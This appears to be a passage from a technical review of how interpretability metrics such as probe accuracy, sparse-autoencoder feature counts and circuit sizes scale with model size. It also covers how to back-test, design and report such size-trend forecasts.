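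The study probed one fixed middle layer at every model size, which avoids the selection bias that comes from choosing the best layer by test accuracy. An older sweep by the same team was discarded because it had chosen the layer that way. In the fully trained 160M and 410M models, the probe's accuracy was at or barely above chance. In the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models it was 65% to 71%, with no clear order among the three. The study left out the 2.8B model because its checkpoints contained duplicate weights.

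If we round probe accuracy to 17% for the two small models and 68% for the three larger ones, a straight line fitted against log size has an R² of 0.68, rises by 37 percentage points per factor of ten, and would reach 100% at about 23B. If we drop the two small models because the probe finds nothing in them, the slope is zero and the forecast is 68% at every size. We cannot tell from five models whether the plateau continues, especially since there is no result at 2.8B and only one point above 1.4B.

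The height of the plateau depends on which layer the probe reads. For the same 1.4B model, accuracy is about 38% at the final layer, between 65% and 71% at the fixed middle layer, and 97% in a second implementation that chose its layer on separate data. A trend across sizes measured at a middle layer may therefore reflect how well that layer suits each model. With the best layer, accuracy could rise by at most 3 points above 1.4B, so this task could show little further improvement in larger models.

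Ravulapalli and Chadha looked for the same pattern in OLMo 2. At the end of the recorded training, the probe's accuracy was 2.3 times the random rate for the 1B model, 1.2 times for 7B and 1.6 times for 13B. The smallest model did best, the reverse of the Pythia result, but the 7B series stops after 34 billion tokens. The release lacks the code that produced these numbers, so they could not check how the code chose layers, and they treat the OLMo 2 results as descriptive only.

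## Trends in feature counts across model sizes

A feature count has no fixed scale, unlike a probe's AUROC. It depends on the dictionary's width (its number of units), the sparsity, the training data and the rule for discarding dead units, all of which the researcher chooses. A trend in feature counts can therefore reflect these choices as easily as differences between the models.

### How the researcher sets the count

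Many of a dictionary's units may never fire. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a 2024 OpenAI study, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues count a unit as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. They compare a 34-million-unit dictionary trained by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic with their own 16-million-unit dictionary, trained on GPT-4. Only 12 million units were alive in the larger dictionary, compared with about 15 million in the smaller one, where only 7% were dead. Gao and colleagues kept units alive mainly by changing the starting weights and adding a training term that revives dead units. Without such measures, up to 90% of the units in their experiments died.

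The rule for discarding units affects the feature count because firing frequencies vary widely. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) ranks the units of three dictionaries for the 2B Gemma 2 model by how often they fire. In the middle of the range, firing frequency falls roughly as a power law of rank, with exponents between −1.00 and −1.20. On such a curve, raising the minimum firing frequency tenfold leaves only a tenth to a seventh as many units.

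Sparsity is the number of units allowed to fire on each token. Gao and colleagues fix it directly by keeping the k largest activations and setting the rest to zero. A wider dictionary needs more training data. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as the 0.65 power of width, so a dictionary eight times as wide needs about four times the tokens. Training every dictionary on the same number of tokens will therefore leave the widest ones undertrained.

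### Fixed width or a fixed multiple

Researchers who train dictionaries for a series of model sizes must choose how to set the width. Mao and colleagues report that the Qwen3 transcoders used for the planning circuits have 163,840 units per layer at every model size. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) instead set the width to 32 times the activation dimension for GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. The table applies both rules to three Qwen3 models, using activation dimensions from *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026).

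| Size | Activation dimension | 163,840 units as a multiple of the dimension | Width at 32 times the dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 2,048 | 80 | 65,536 |
| 4B | 2,560 | 64 | 81,920 |
| 8B | 4,096 | 40 | 131,072 |

Suppose nearly every unit fires and the researcher counts all live units as features. Under the first rule, the count is 163,840 at every size, so the forecast for a trillion parameters is the same. Under the second rule, the count follows a power law with an exponent of 0.44 and an R² of 0.94, which forecasts about a million features at one trillion parameters. The forecasts reflect nothing about the models except how quickly the Qwen team increased their width with size.

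Both width rules are in use at 8B. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) used transcoders with 131,072 units for an 8B Llama 3.1 model, which is 32 times the model's dimension. A difference in live units between these transcoders and the 8B Qwen3 transcoders could therefore come from the width rule as well as the model.

A fixed dictionary width can also create a trend in a quantity that looks independent of width. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open transcoders for models of 1B to 27B parameters and found that many transcoder units are near copies of a single MLP neuron, with closely matching input and output weights. They called these units neuron features. In the four Gemma 3 sizes, from 1B to 27B, neuron features make up 3.6%, 7.2%, 10.7% and 17.7% of the dictionary.

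These four points lie almost exactly on a power law, with an exponent of 0.47 and an R² of 0.99. Extrapolating the fit to one trillion parameters gives a forecast of 92% of all units being copies of neurons, with a 95% prediction interval from 45% to 187%. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't make that forecast. They attribute the trend to larger models having more neurons while the transcoder width stays the same. The trend might be flat if transcoder width increased with model size.

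### What Gao and colleagues found for larger models

A better question than how many units fire is how many a dictionary needs to represent a model's activations well. Gao and colleagues measured the reconstruction error, scaled so that always predicting the average activation scores 1. For GPT-4 they fitted a joint law in width M and sparsity k:

L(M, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26·ln k − 0.017·ln M − 0.042·ln k·ln M) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085·ln k).

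The first term falls as a power of width, with an exponent of −(0.017 + 0.042·ln k), where k is the number of units allowed to fire. A wider dictionary therefore helps more when k is larger. The second term does not depend on width, so it acts as a floor. Including it improved the fits substantially, which surprised the researchers, since an arbitrarily large dictionary could reconstruct everything. They suspect that part of each activation vector is unstructured noise. The exponent was only −0.04 on pure random data, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 small, so error from noise would fall slowly enough with width to look almost like a floor.

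Solving the law for M gives the width needed for a given error. The widths below use the published coefficients, and the largest far exceed those of any dictionary in the fit.

| Target error | Units needed at k = 32 | Units needed at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.3 million | 89,000 |
| 0.30 | 16 million | 410,000 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 billion | 4.4 million |

The same model seems to need a dictionary of either 16 million or 410,000 units to reach the same error, depending on how many units may fire at once (k). At k = 32, the error cannot fall below 0.20, and the required width grows extremely fast as the target approaches that floor. Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train their 16-million-unit dictionary to convergence, so they left it out of the series used to fit this kind of law.

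OpenAI researchers also trained dictionaries on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup, with k fixed at 32. Larger models needed more units to reach the same error, "and the exponent is worse", meaning that the error falls more slowly as the dictionary widens. This is the most direct published evidence that the number of features needed grows with model size, but it is reported in only one sentence and one plot. The text does not give the number of models, their sizes, the exponents or the uncertainties on those exponents. Nobody outside OpenAI could therefore use the result to compute the width needed for a model ten times larger, or an interval around that width.

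Exponents reported elsewhere in the study show how many more units a smaller exponent could require. Halving the part of the error above the floor takes about 14 times as many units at GPT-2 small's exponent of 0.26, and about 71 times as many at the 0.16 that the joint law implies for GPT-4 at k = 32. This comparison only illustrates the possible size of the effect, because the two models belong to different families and the researchers examined them at different relative depths. The researchers also describe some of their individual power-law fits as noisy, especially for GPT-4, because they tried only a coarse set of learning rates.

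If the exponent changes with model size, a forecast needs a second extrapolation. A researcher would have to fit the exponent at each size, fit a trend through those exponents, and then use the predicted exponent to find the width. The width calculation would multiply any error in the predicted exponent, because the width depends on the exponent's inverse.

### Many units for one feature

A predictable fall in reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the dictionary is finding new concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models how training distributes units among features, assuming that each unit serves one feature and that the features occupy perpendicular parts of activation space.

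In the simplest version, every feature is either present or absent and one unit captures it completely. The best dictionary of M units then covers the M most common features, one per unit. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), this version also produces a power law, with reconstruction loss falling as M^(−α).

Some features may be manifolds, which vary continuously in several dimensions, as points on a circle do. When Michaud and colleagues trained small dictionaries on a circle, adding units kept lowering the loss slightly, up to dozens of units, because each unit covered a shorter arc of the circle. A new unit may therefore reduce the loss more by refining a common feature than by capturing a rare one.

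To see when this happens, suppose that every feature's loss falls as m^(−β) when it has m units. Training has to minimise Σ pᵢ·mᵢ^(−β), where pᵢ is the feature's frequency, while the mᵢ add up to M. At the optimum, one more unit must help equally wherever it goes, so pᵢ·mᵢ^(−β−1) is the same for every feature. This gives

mᵢ ∝ i^(−γ), with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β).

If β is larger than α, γ is below 1 and the number of features covered grows in proportion to M. If β is smaller than α, γ is above 1, so the most common features take up a fixed share of the units at any width and the number of features covered grows only as M^(1/γ).

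With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, the most common feature takes up about a third of all units, and a dictionary of 131,072 units covers about 1,800 features. A dictionary eight times as wide covers 4.3 times as many. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a milder case in which only the most common feature is a manifold and every other feature needs one unit. In that case, a dictionary of 100 million units still covered only 3 million features.

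They leave open whether real dictionaries behave this way, because α and β are unknown. They estimate α at 0.5 to 0.7 from firing frequencies in two dictionaries for a Gemma 2 model, which fell with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. But by their definition the slope should be −(1 + α), so those figures would make α negative, which their model does not allow. The slopes that Peter and Søgaard measured would put α between 0 and 0.2. For hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, so α could be above or below β. Unit frequencies also do not reliably reflect feature frequencies if several units share one feature, which is the case in question.

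There is some evidence against the pessimistic case. When the points on a sphere also varied in their distance from the centre, which Michaud and colleagues consider more realistic, the loss levelled off after about two units per dimension. Units crowded onto one manifold should point in nearly the same direction, but in the Gemma 2 dictionaries Michaud and colleagues examined, only 10 to 100 units had a near duplicate. In the dictionary where they checked those duplicates, all of them were dead.

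### Features that change with the seed or the width

Training a dictionary twice is a direct way to find out which of its units correspond to something in the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*) trained a dictionary with 131,000 units on an 8B Llama 3 model, changing only the random seed between runs, and just 30% of the features appeared in both. Dictionaries that keep the k largest activations were less stable across seeds than those with a penalty on total activation.

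*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust across two seeds. Both findings can be true if overall error and sparsity are similar across runs but the individual units differ.

Agreement between training runs was higher for much narrower dictionaries. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 units each on one layer of GPT-2. They counted two units as the same feature if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a probability of about 0.75 of reappearing in another run. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

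The unstable features matter less to the model, since removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and the next-word predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features of different runs together span nearly the same region of activation space, so they are not pure noise. Training seems to divide that region differently each time, so the number and identity of the features in it are not reproducible.

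The number of reproducible features depends much less on width than the number of units does. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, with k = 64. Their test is stricter because a unit's input and output directions must both match.

| Units | Found in both runs | Share of the dictionary | Found in both runs and also neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 7,600 |
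| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 10,500 |

A 32-fold increase in dictionary width raised the number of reproducible features only 2.2-fold, so their share of the dictionary fell from 30% to 2%. Seed agreement is therefore a poor metric for comparing model sizes unless the dictionary width is the same for every model. If a researcher widens the dictionary along with the model, agreement will tend to fall with model size even if the models themselves don't cause the decline.

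Features can also split as a dictionary grows. A unit that fires on all dates in a narrow dictionary might be replaced by separate units for years, months and weekdays in a wider one. The feature count would rise from one to three, although the model may represent dates exactly as before. According to the summary by Gerasimov and colleagues, Leask and colleagues found in 2025 that features vary with dictionary size and can be merged across dictionaries, and argued that the units are not canonical. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski did not see splitting in their transcoders by default. The typical matched neuron did have two units in the 4B Gemma 3 transcoder, usually one for each sign of its activation.

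### Quantities that could be compared across sizes

One candidate is the width needed for a fixed reconstruction error, which Gao and colleagues in effect plotted. This removes the arbitrary choice of width from the comparison, but the researcher must train several dictionaries per model and still choose k. Fixing k may also put larger models at a disadvantage if they use more features on each token. The measured width is imprecise as well. Under the joint law for GPT-4 at k = 32 and a target of 0.30, mismeasuring the reconstruction error by 0.01 changes the required width by a factor of about 1.8. If the widths at the five Qwen3 sizes with transcoders deviated from a power law by that factor, the 95% interval at one trillion parameters would extend a factor of about 100 in each direction.

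Another candidate is the share of a fixed list of concepts that a dictionary recovers. Gao and colleagues drew up 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as sentiment and the occupations of people in Wikidata, and searched for the single unit that best predicts each answer. This takes little compute, and the same list works for every model. They warn that the score is noisy and relies on the researcher knowing which features are natural. Scores on a list simple enough for a 1B model would also approach the maximum in larger models, and a wider dictionary offers more units from which to pick the best.

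A high score does not prove that a concept has its own unit. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases in this way, using the model's own neurons in place of dictionary units. The best neurons reached an average AUROC of 0.988, yet almost none fired most strongly on the phrase they were chosen to detect, compared with 75.6% of transcoder units. A concept list should therefore include a check of what each chosen unit responds to most.

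A third option is to replace the model's activations with the reconstruction and measure how much of its performance survives. On a scale where the intact model scores 100% and a model with those activations set to zero scores 0%, the 16-million-unit dictionary for GPT-4 scores 98.2%. But Gao and colleagues calculate that the resulting loss is what a model with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute would achieve. The compute figure is more informative and has the same meaning at every model size, but it requires a curve of loss against compute for the model family, which most outsiders would have to estimate from a few released models.

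Counting only the features that reappear under a new seed would exclude units that depend on chance. In the 4B Gemma 3 model, this count grew by only 8% as the dictionary widened from 256,000 to one million units, so a researcher could widen the dictionary until the count settles and plot that value. However, this requires training each dictionary twice, and the count depends on the similarity threshold. At most widths, more than half of the reproducible features were neuron features, and their total of 22,000 is close to the layer's 20,480 neurons (counting positive and negative activations separately). A trend in the count might therefore only reflect how many neurons each model has.

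These trends are hard to extrapolate to the largest open models, which are mixtures of experts with far more neurons than a dense model of similar activation width. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with an expansion factor below four, which they say practically rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models. Neurons in these models may also behave differently. In Gemma 4's 26B mixture-of-experts model, the best neuron responded most strongly to the right two-word phrase in 20.1% of cases, compared with almost none in the dense models.

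## Testing forecasts on larger models and designing better size series

Researchers can test a size trend without waiting for a larger model by forecasting the metric for the largest models in a series from the smaller ones alone, then comparing the forecasts with measurements. Wu and Wei did this for probes and recorded each forecast before measuring, but researchers usually don't test trends in circuits and features this way.

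### A back-test in six steps

1. Fix the procedure. Choose the metric's settings, the rule for picking a layer, the curve and the axes, looking only at the k smallest models. A straight line needs k of at least three to have an interval at all.
2. Fit those k models and write down a forecast and a 95% prediction interval for every larger one.
3. Measure the larger models without changing anything.
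4. For each of them, record the signed error, whether the interval contained the measurement, and the distance, which is the base-10 logarithm of the target's size divided by the largest fitted size.
5. Score simple rules on the same targets, starting with the rule that repeats the last measured value.
6. Add the next model to the fit and start again, until only the largest model is left to forecast.

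The table shows the procedure applied to Lugoloobi and Russell's rank correlations for competition maths in six base Qwen2.5 models, using a straight-line fit against log size.

| Sizes in the fit | Target | Distance | Forecast | 95% interval | Measured | Line's error | Last value's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B–7B | 14B | 0.30 | 0.838 | 0.70 to 0.97 | 0.841 | −0.003 | −0.003 |
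| 1.5B–7B | 32B | 0.66 | 0.835 | 0.65 to 1.02 | 0.855 | −0.020 | −0.017 |
| 1.5B–7B | 72B | 1.01 | 0.832 | 0.60 to 1.06 | 0.874 | −0.042 | −0.036 |
| 1.5B–14B | 32B | 0.36 | 0.838 | 0.808 to 0.868 | 0.855 | −0.017 | −0.014 |
| 1.5B–14B | 72B | 0.71 | 0.836 | 0.799 to 0.873 | 0.874 | −0.038 | −0.033 |
| 1.5B–32B | 72B | 0.35 | 0.850 | 0.817 to 0.883 | 0.874 | −0.024 | −0.019 |

The line never predicts better than repeating the last value. Its errors grow with distance and all have the same sign, because the series bends upwards at the largest sizes.

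Five of the six intervals contain the measurement and the other just misses it, but some of the intervals are very wide. Two of the intervals from three-model fits include correlations above 1. Because a vague forecast can achieve good coverage, a common remedy is to score each 95% interval by its width plus 40 times the distance by which the measurement missed it. For the 72B target, the three fits score 0.46, 0.09 and 0.07, where lower is better.

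One series is also weak evidence about whether intervals have their stated coverage. Even if the six forecasts were independent, intervals with true 95% coverage would contain all six measurements only 74% of the time, and intervals with 80% coverage would do so 26% of the time. The forecasts are not independent, since three of them concern the same 72B model. Testing coverage takes many series, or at least many metrics that don't share errors.

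Even small forecast errors can indicate a systematic problem if they all have the same sign. *ArchSpace* (2026) compared a frozen scaling law for pretraining loss with a sweep of new training runs. It reports an average error of only 1.02%, but the law overpredicted every loss. The sweep used more tokens per parameter than the runs used to fit the law, and a different learning-rate warm-up, so the change in recipe may have shifted the whole curve.

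Simple forecasting rules can be hard to beat. *Predictable Scaling* (2026) forecasts the performance of full-size recommendation models from scaled-down copies. Using the small copy's score unchanged as the forecast gave an error within the variation between repeated runs, and a more flexible statistical model cut the average error by about 15%. But a forecaster can look better than it is when compared with a weak rule. In an example from *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 forecast the rest of a training run's loss curve from its early part and a description of the run. Its average error was 0.045, against 1.24 for repeating the last value, which was a weak rule because loss was still falling fast. Without the description, its error was 0.58.

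### Where one more model helps most

Suppose a researcher has measured a metric at four model sizes, evenly spaced on a log scale from 1B to 100B, and wants to forecast it at 10T, 100 times the largest size measured. The half-width of the 95% interval is 9.9 times the residual scatter s. The next table shows the effect of adding a fifth model at different sizes.

| Fifth model | Half-width at 10T |
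|---|---|
| 10B, the middle of the range | 7.3 s |
| Second training run at 1B | 6.8 s |
| Second training run at 100B | 6.2 s |
| 0.1B, one order below the range | 5.8 s |
| 320B, half an order above | 5.5 s |
| 1T, one order above | 5.0 s |

Adding a model in the middle of the size range helps almost entirely by improving the noise estimate, which lowers the t multiplier from 4.30 to 3.18. It doesn't increase the spread of sizes (Sxx), so the slope's standard error stays the same for a given noise level. Adding a model at 1T more than doubles Sxx and moves the average size closer to the target.

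Measuring the larger model also tests the shape of the curve, an advantage the half-width doesn't reflect. In the invented faithfulness series, the straight line and the curve that levels off at 0.90 are too close to tell apart at 100B, but at 1T they differ by almost three times the scatter of one measurement.

If developers train larger models on proportionally more tokens, the 1T run costs 100 times as much as the 100B run. The 0.1B model costs a millionth as much as the 100B run and looks nearly as useful in the table. But a model that small may fail the task altogether, and it is harder to tune, so it is likely to deviate from the line more than the formula assumes.

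Lourie and colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed compute budget for tuning runs between model sizes. Each size's share depends on how much compute a run takes, how hard that size is to tune, and its leverage, the weight of its measurement in the forecast. With four evenly spaced sizes and a target one step beyond, the weights are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from smallest to largest. If a run at each size takes four times as much compute as a run at the size below, the largest size should get about 20% fewer runs than the second largest but roughly three times the compute. The second-smallest size, with a weight of zero, gets only the single run needed for the fit. They left testing this plan to future work. In their comparison of two designs, they used three widely separated sizes, two for the fit and one for the check, because they considered a few distant sizes more informative than many close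 ones.

An added large model only helps if it shares the recipe of the others. In the example above, the 1T model's weight in the 10T forecast is 0.97. If its developer used different data or distillation and this shifted the metric by 0.05, the forecast would move by almost the full 0.05, and the shift would be undetectable with only five points. Keeping the recipe fixed can be hard. Marin, a project that publicly documents its model training, reused its 8B data mixture and training schedule for a 32B model. Most of the setup carried over, but the loss became unstable around steps 70,000 to 80,000 and the team had to change the setup mid-run.

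### Treating the family as the unit

A forecast for a model outside the measured families needs an estimate of how much families differ, which a hierarchical model provides. Each family j has its own line, y = a_j + b_j·x, and the slopes b_j are drawn from a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation τ. Fitting the hierarchical model estimates β and τ along with the individual lines.

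Such a model pulls imprecise slopes towards the average, β. If a family's own slope has standard error u, the model gives it a weight of τ²/(τ² + u²) and gives the rest to β. For example, Ministral 3 had a probe exponent of 0.104, estimated from three sizes. With illustrative values of 0.08 for the standard error, 0.10 for τ and 0.25 for β, the weight is 0.61 and the adjusted exponent is 0.16. The exponent of a family with seven sizes would barely change.

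However, there are only a few families. The five exponents that Wu and Wei published for one probe and one task have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.12. If each exponent is treated as exact, the 95% interval for a sixth family's exponent runs from −0.12 to 0.62, so a hundredfold increase in size could multiply the probe error by anything from 0.06 to 1.7. Part of the 0.12 is estimation noise in the short series, which a full hierarchical fit would remove, but five families give only a rough estimate of the remaining variation between families.

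The next table shows how slowly this improves. It gives the 95% range for the true τ and the half-width of the interval for a new family's slope, both as multiples of the estimated τ.

| Families | Range for τ | Half-width for a new slope |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 2.1 |

Hierarchical models can be fitted even with two or three families, but the usual maximum-likelihood fit then often sets τ to zero and reports a single shared slope with a narrow interval. A Bayesian fit avoids this, but its τ depends heavily on the prior. In both cases, the result depends mostly on the analyst's choices, not the data. Hierarchical models are more useful when the target's own family has a few smaller members, because those members already give a rough slope and the other families only help stabilize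 it.

### Pretraining loss as the horizontal axis

Parameter count alone describes a model poorly, because developers also choose the number of training tokens, the architecture and the tuning. Pretraining loss, measured on the same text for every model, reflects all of these choices. If an internal metric depended only on loss, researchers could plot it against loss without correcting for the fact that larger Gemma 3 models were trained on more tokens.

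The best support for this idea comes from behaviour. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 model checkpoints to ask what determines how loss on ordinary text translates into loss on test questions. They trained a 417M transformer and a 420M Mamba model (an architecture without attention), added public models, and changed one factor at a time. Within each configuration, the two losses followed a shifted power law,

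L_test = K·(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test,

in which the two E terms are the floors for each kind of text, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially. Changing the architecture or the tokenizer moved it slightly, and model size, context length and optimiser settings had little or no effect. To compare models with different tokenizers, they measured loss in bits per byte of text.

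The method therefore works only for models trained on the same data. Even models trained on the Pile, a large public text collection, and models trained on its deduplicated copy fell on slightly different curves. Loss could replace size within Pythia or any other series with one data mixture, but it can't put Qwen and Gemma on a common axis.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) objects that average loss is an arbitrary bottleneck because it hides which tokens the model has learned to predict. It proposes feeding the individual token losses to a neural network instead, but that network would need many training examples, which interpretability researchers don't have. The choice of text for measuring the loss matters too. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models trained on two web collections. On a set of conversational questions, one collection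 seemed better when they measured loss on web text, and the other when they measured it on program code.

Pythia's checkpoints allow a direct check of whether internal metrics follow loss, which should not be assumed. Researchers can compare the probe errors or circuits of a small model late in training with those of a larger model that had the same loss earlier in training. Circuit size will probably differ between the two, because the number of available heads and connections depends on the architecture, but probe error is more likely to match.

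Plotting a metric against loss rather than model size also requires two extrapolations instead of one. The forecaster first predicts the larger model's loss, then extends the fitted curve to that loss, which is lower than any measured. Near the loss floor, large differences in size correspond to tiny differences in loss, so a small error in the predicted loss can cause a large error in the predicted metric. For closed models, outsiders usually know neither the loss nor the size.

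### Series built for the purpose

The cleaner solution is to train a full grid, with every size at every token count. This removes the collinearity between size and tokens that spoiled the Gemma 3 regression.

*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) comes close to such a grid. It trained and released 255 models, 85 on each of three datasets, at fixed compute budgets between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations. At a fixed budget, a larger model gets proportionally fewer tokens, so the slope against size is b − c, in the notation of the omitted-variable formula. Comparing budgets separates b from c, and comparing datasets tests whether the slopes carry over to other data. The models are small, though, since at 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁰ operations are enough to train a model of only about 0.9B parameters.

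Marin's Delphi suite extends further, with training compute from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations under one recipe. It includes commercially impractical combinations of model size and data, such as *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, a 6.7B model trained on about one token per parameter. The largest model has 25B parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens.

Lourie and colleagues built token grids with much less compute. They trained each model once at a steady learning rate and saved eight evenly spaced checkpoints. From each checkpoint they branched off a short extra run, 25% as long as the training so far, in which the learning rate fell to nearly zero. Unlike ordinary checkpoints, the eight resulting models have gone through the final decline of the learning rate. Producing them takes about 2.1 times the compute of the main run, compared with 5.6 times for separate runs.

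Their standard architecture would suit circuit research too. Attention heads have the same width at every size, and depth and width grow together. If each head and MLP counts as a node, the seven models from 4M to 268M have 4, 12, 20, 42, 90, 156 and 272 nodes, with no dip like the one at Pythia's 1.0B model. But models this small can't do most of the tasks worth explaining.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* reports that adding parameters while holding the dataset fixed leads to overfitting under the usual recipes. Loss falls as a power law in size only after regularization is retuned (the optimal weight decay was 30 times the standard value). A series for forecasting also has to resemble its target. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a ladder of increasingly large models for testing changes to a training recipe. The final run would repeat some of its data, but small models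 on short runs would see each text only once, so the small runs needed a smaller pool of data to make them repeat it too.

A suitable series of single runs at 1B, 3.2B, 10B, 32B and 100B parameters, each on 5.7 trillion tokens, would cost about $12.5 million at the price the Olmo team paid per operation. The 100B model alone would cost $8.6 million. An interpretability group can't afford that, but a developer already training a large model could add the smaller ones for less than half of the large model's cost.

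### Why loss forecasts succeed and task forecasts often fail

Pretraining loss has the best record of long extrapolation. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most 10,000 times less compute. OpenAI fitted a power law in compute plus a floor, L = a·C^b + c, to losses on its internal code, which was not in the training data. It made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using partial results, and reports high accuracy. If tokens grow in proportion to model size, a factor of 10,000 in compute is a factor of 100 in parameters, the same ratio as from 100B to 10T.

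Later tests with published errors extrapolate less far. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that a pre-registered forecast of the 25B model's final loss was within 0.2% of the actual value and used 300 times less compute than the training run. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) fitted scaling laws for low-precision training to the three smaller sizes in each of two model series, then tested them on the largest size. An existing law had average errors of 0.39% and 0.08% in the two series.

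These forecasts all concern one well-behaved quantity, and one accurate forecast is weak evidence about the method. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that curves fitting the same runs equally well can diverge widely at 300 times the compute, so a forecast from another of those curves could have been wrong. Even a small error in loss can be too large to choose between recipes. In *ArchSpace*, the 1.02% error is about 0.025, while the best recipe and two close alternatives had losses between 2.488 and 2.496. The ranking by loss also didn't predict the ranking on benchmarks, since one of the higher-loss recipes came first on every benchmark compared.

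Forecasts of performance on individual tasks are much worse. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) related loss to the average score over many tasks and left single tasks for future work. Lourie, Hu and Cho then examined its 46 tasks individually. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

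The trend for a task could also change with the setup. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks that appear in two independent studies and found that the trends differed for three. Scores on a common-sense test rose and fell in the study that offered fewer answer choices and followed a clean law in the other. Scores on a set of yes-or-no questions showed no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

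This result differs from that of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found orderly curves nearly everywhere, but the two are compatible. Part of the difference is the metric. They measured the loss on the correct answer, which can fall smoothly while accuracy stays at chance, as it did for their Mamba model on a set of hard science questions. Lourie and colleagues also argue in their 2026 study, *Small-Scale Experiments*, that with fixed data, models with equal loss have equal capabilities, even when nobody can predict what those capabilities will be at a lower loss. Equal loss would then let a forecaster compare two existing models but not predict the rest of the curve.

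Internal metrics are probably more like task scores than like loss. Training minimises loss directly, on trillions of tokens, and developers fit the scaling law for loss to dozens or hundreds of runs with their own recipe. Training does not directly minimise an internal metric such as the number of heads in a circuit, and researchers measure it on perhaps 70 prompts, in a handful of models that somebody else trained, with tools whose settings change the result. The published trends already include several of the irregular shapes, such as the peak at 4B for the memory circuits in Qwen3.

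Probe error in Qwen2.5 is the clearest exception. Like loss, it is continuous, is measured on a large test set, and follows a nearly straight trend on logarithmic axes. That suggests choosing metrics with these properties, but the trend of a smooth metric can still bend beyond the largest measured model.

### What a trend claim should report

*(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that many leave out details needed to reproduce their conclusions. It offers a checklist but avoids strict rules, because no known procedure guarantees a good fit. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) adds that the optimiser, the measure of misfit and the starting values can each change the fitted curve. For an internal metric measured across model sizes, a reader needs at least the following:

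- the number of separate pretraining runs, their sizes, and whether those sizes count embeddings and inactive experts
- the measured value for every model in a table, with the spread over seeds or prompts and a note of which one it is
- the token count, data, distillation and further training of each model
- the metric's settings (layer rule, faithfulness threshold, dictionary width), how many alternatives the researchers tried, and any model or family they dropped, with the date of that decision
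- the curve, the axes, any fixed floor or ceiling, and the fitting method
- the slope with its standard error, the residual scatter, and a 95% prediction interval at a named target size
- the forecast of at least one other curve that fits about as well
- back-test errors and coverage by distance, beside the errors from repeating the last value
- the longest distance that the back-test covered, next to the distance of the forecast
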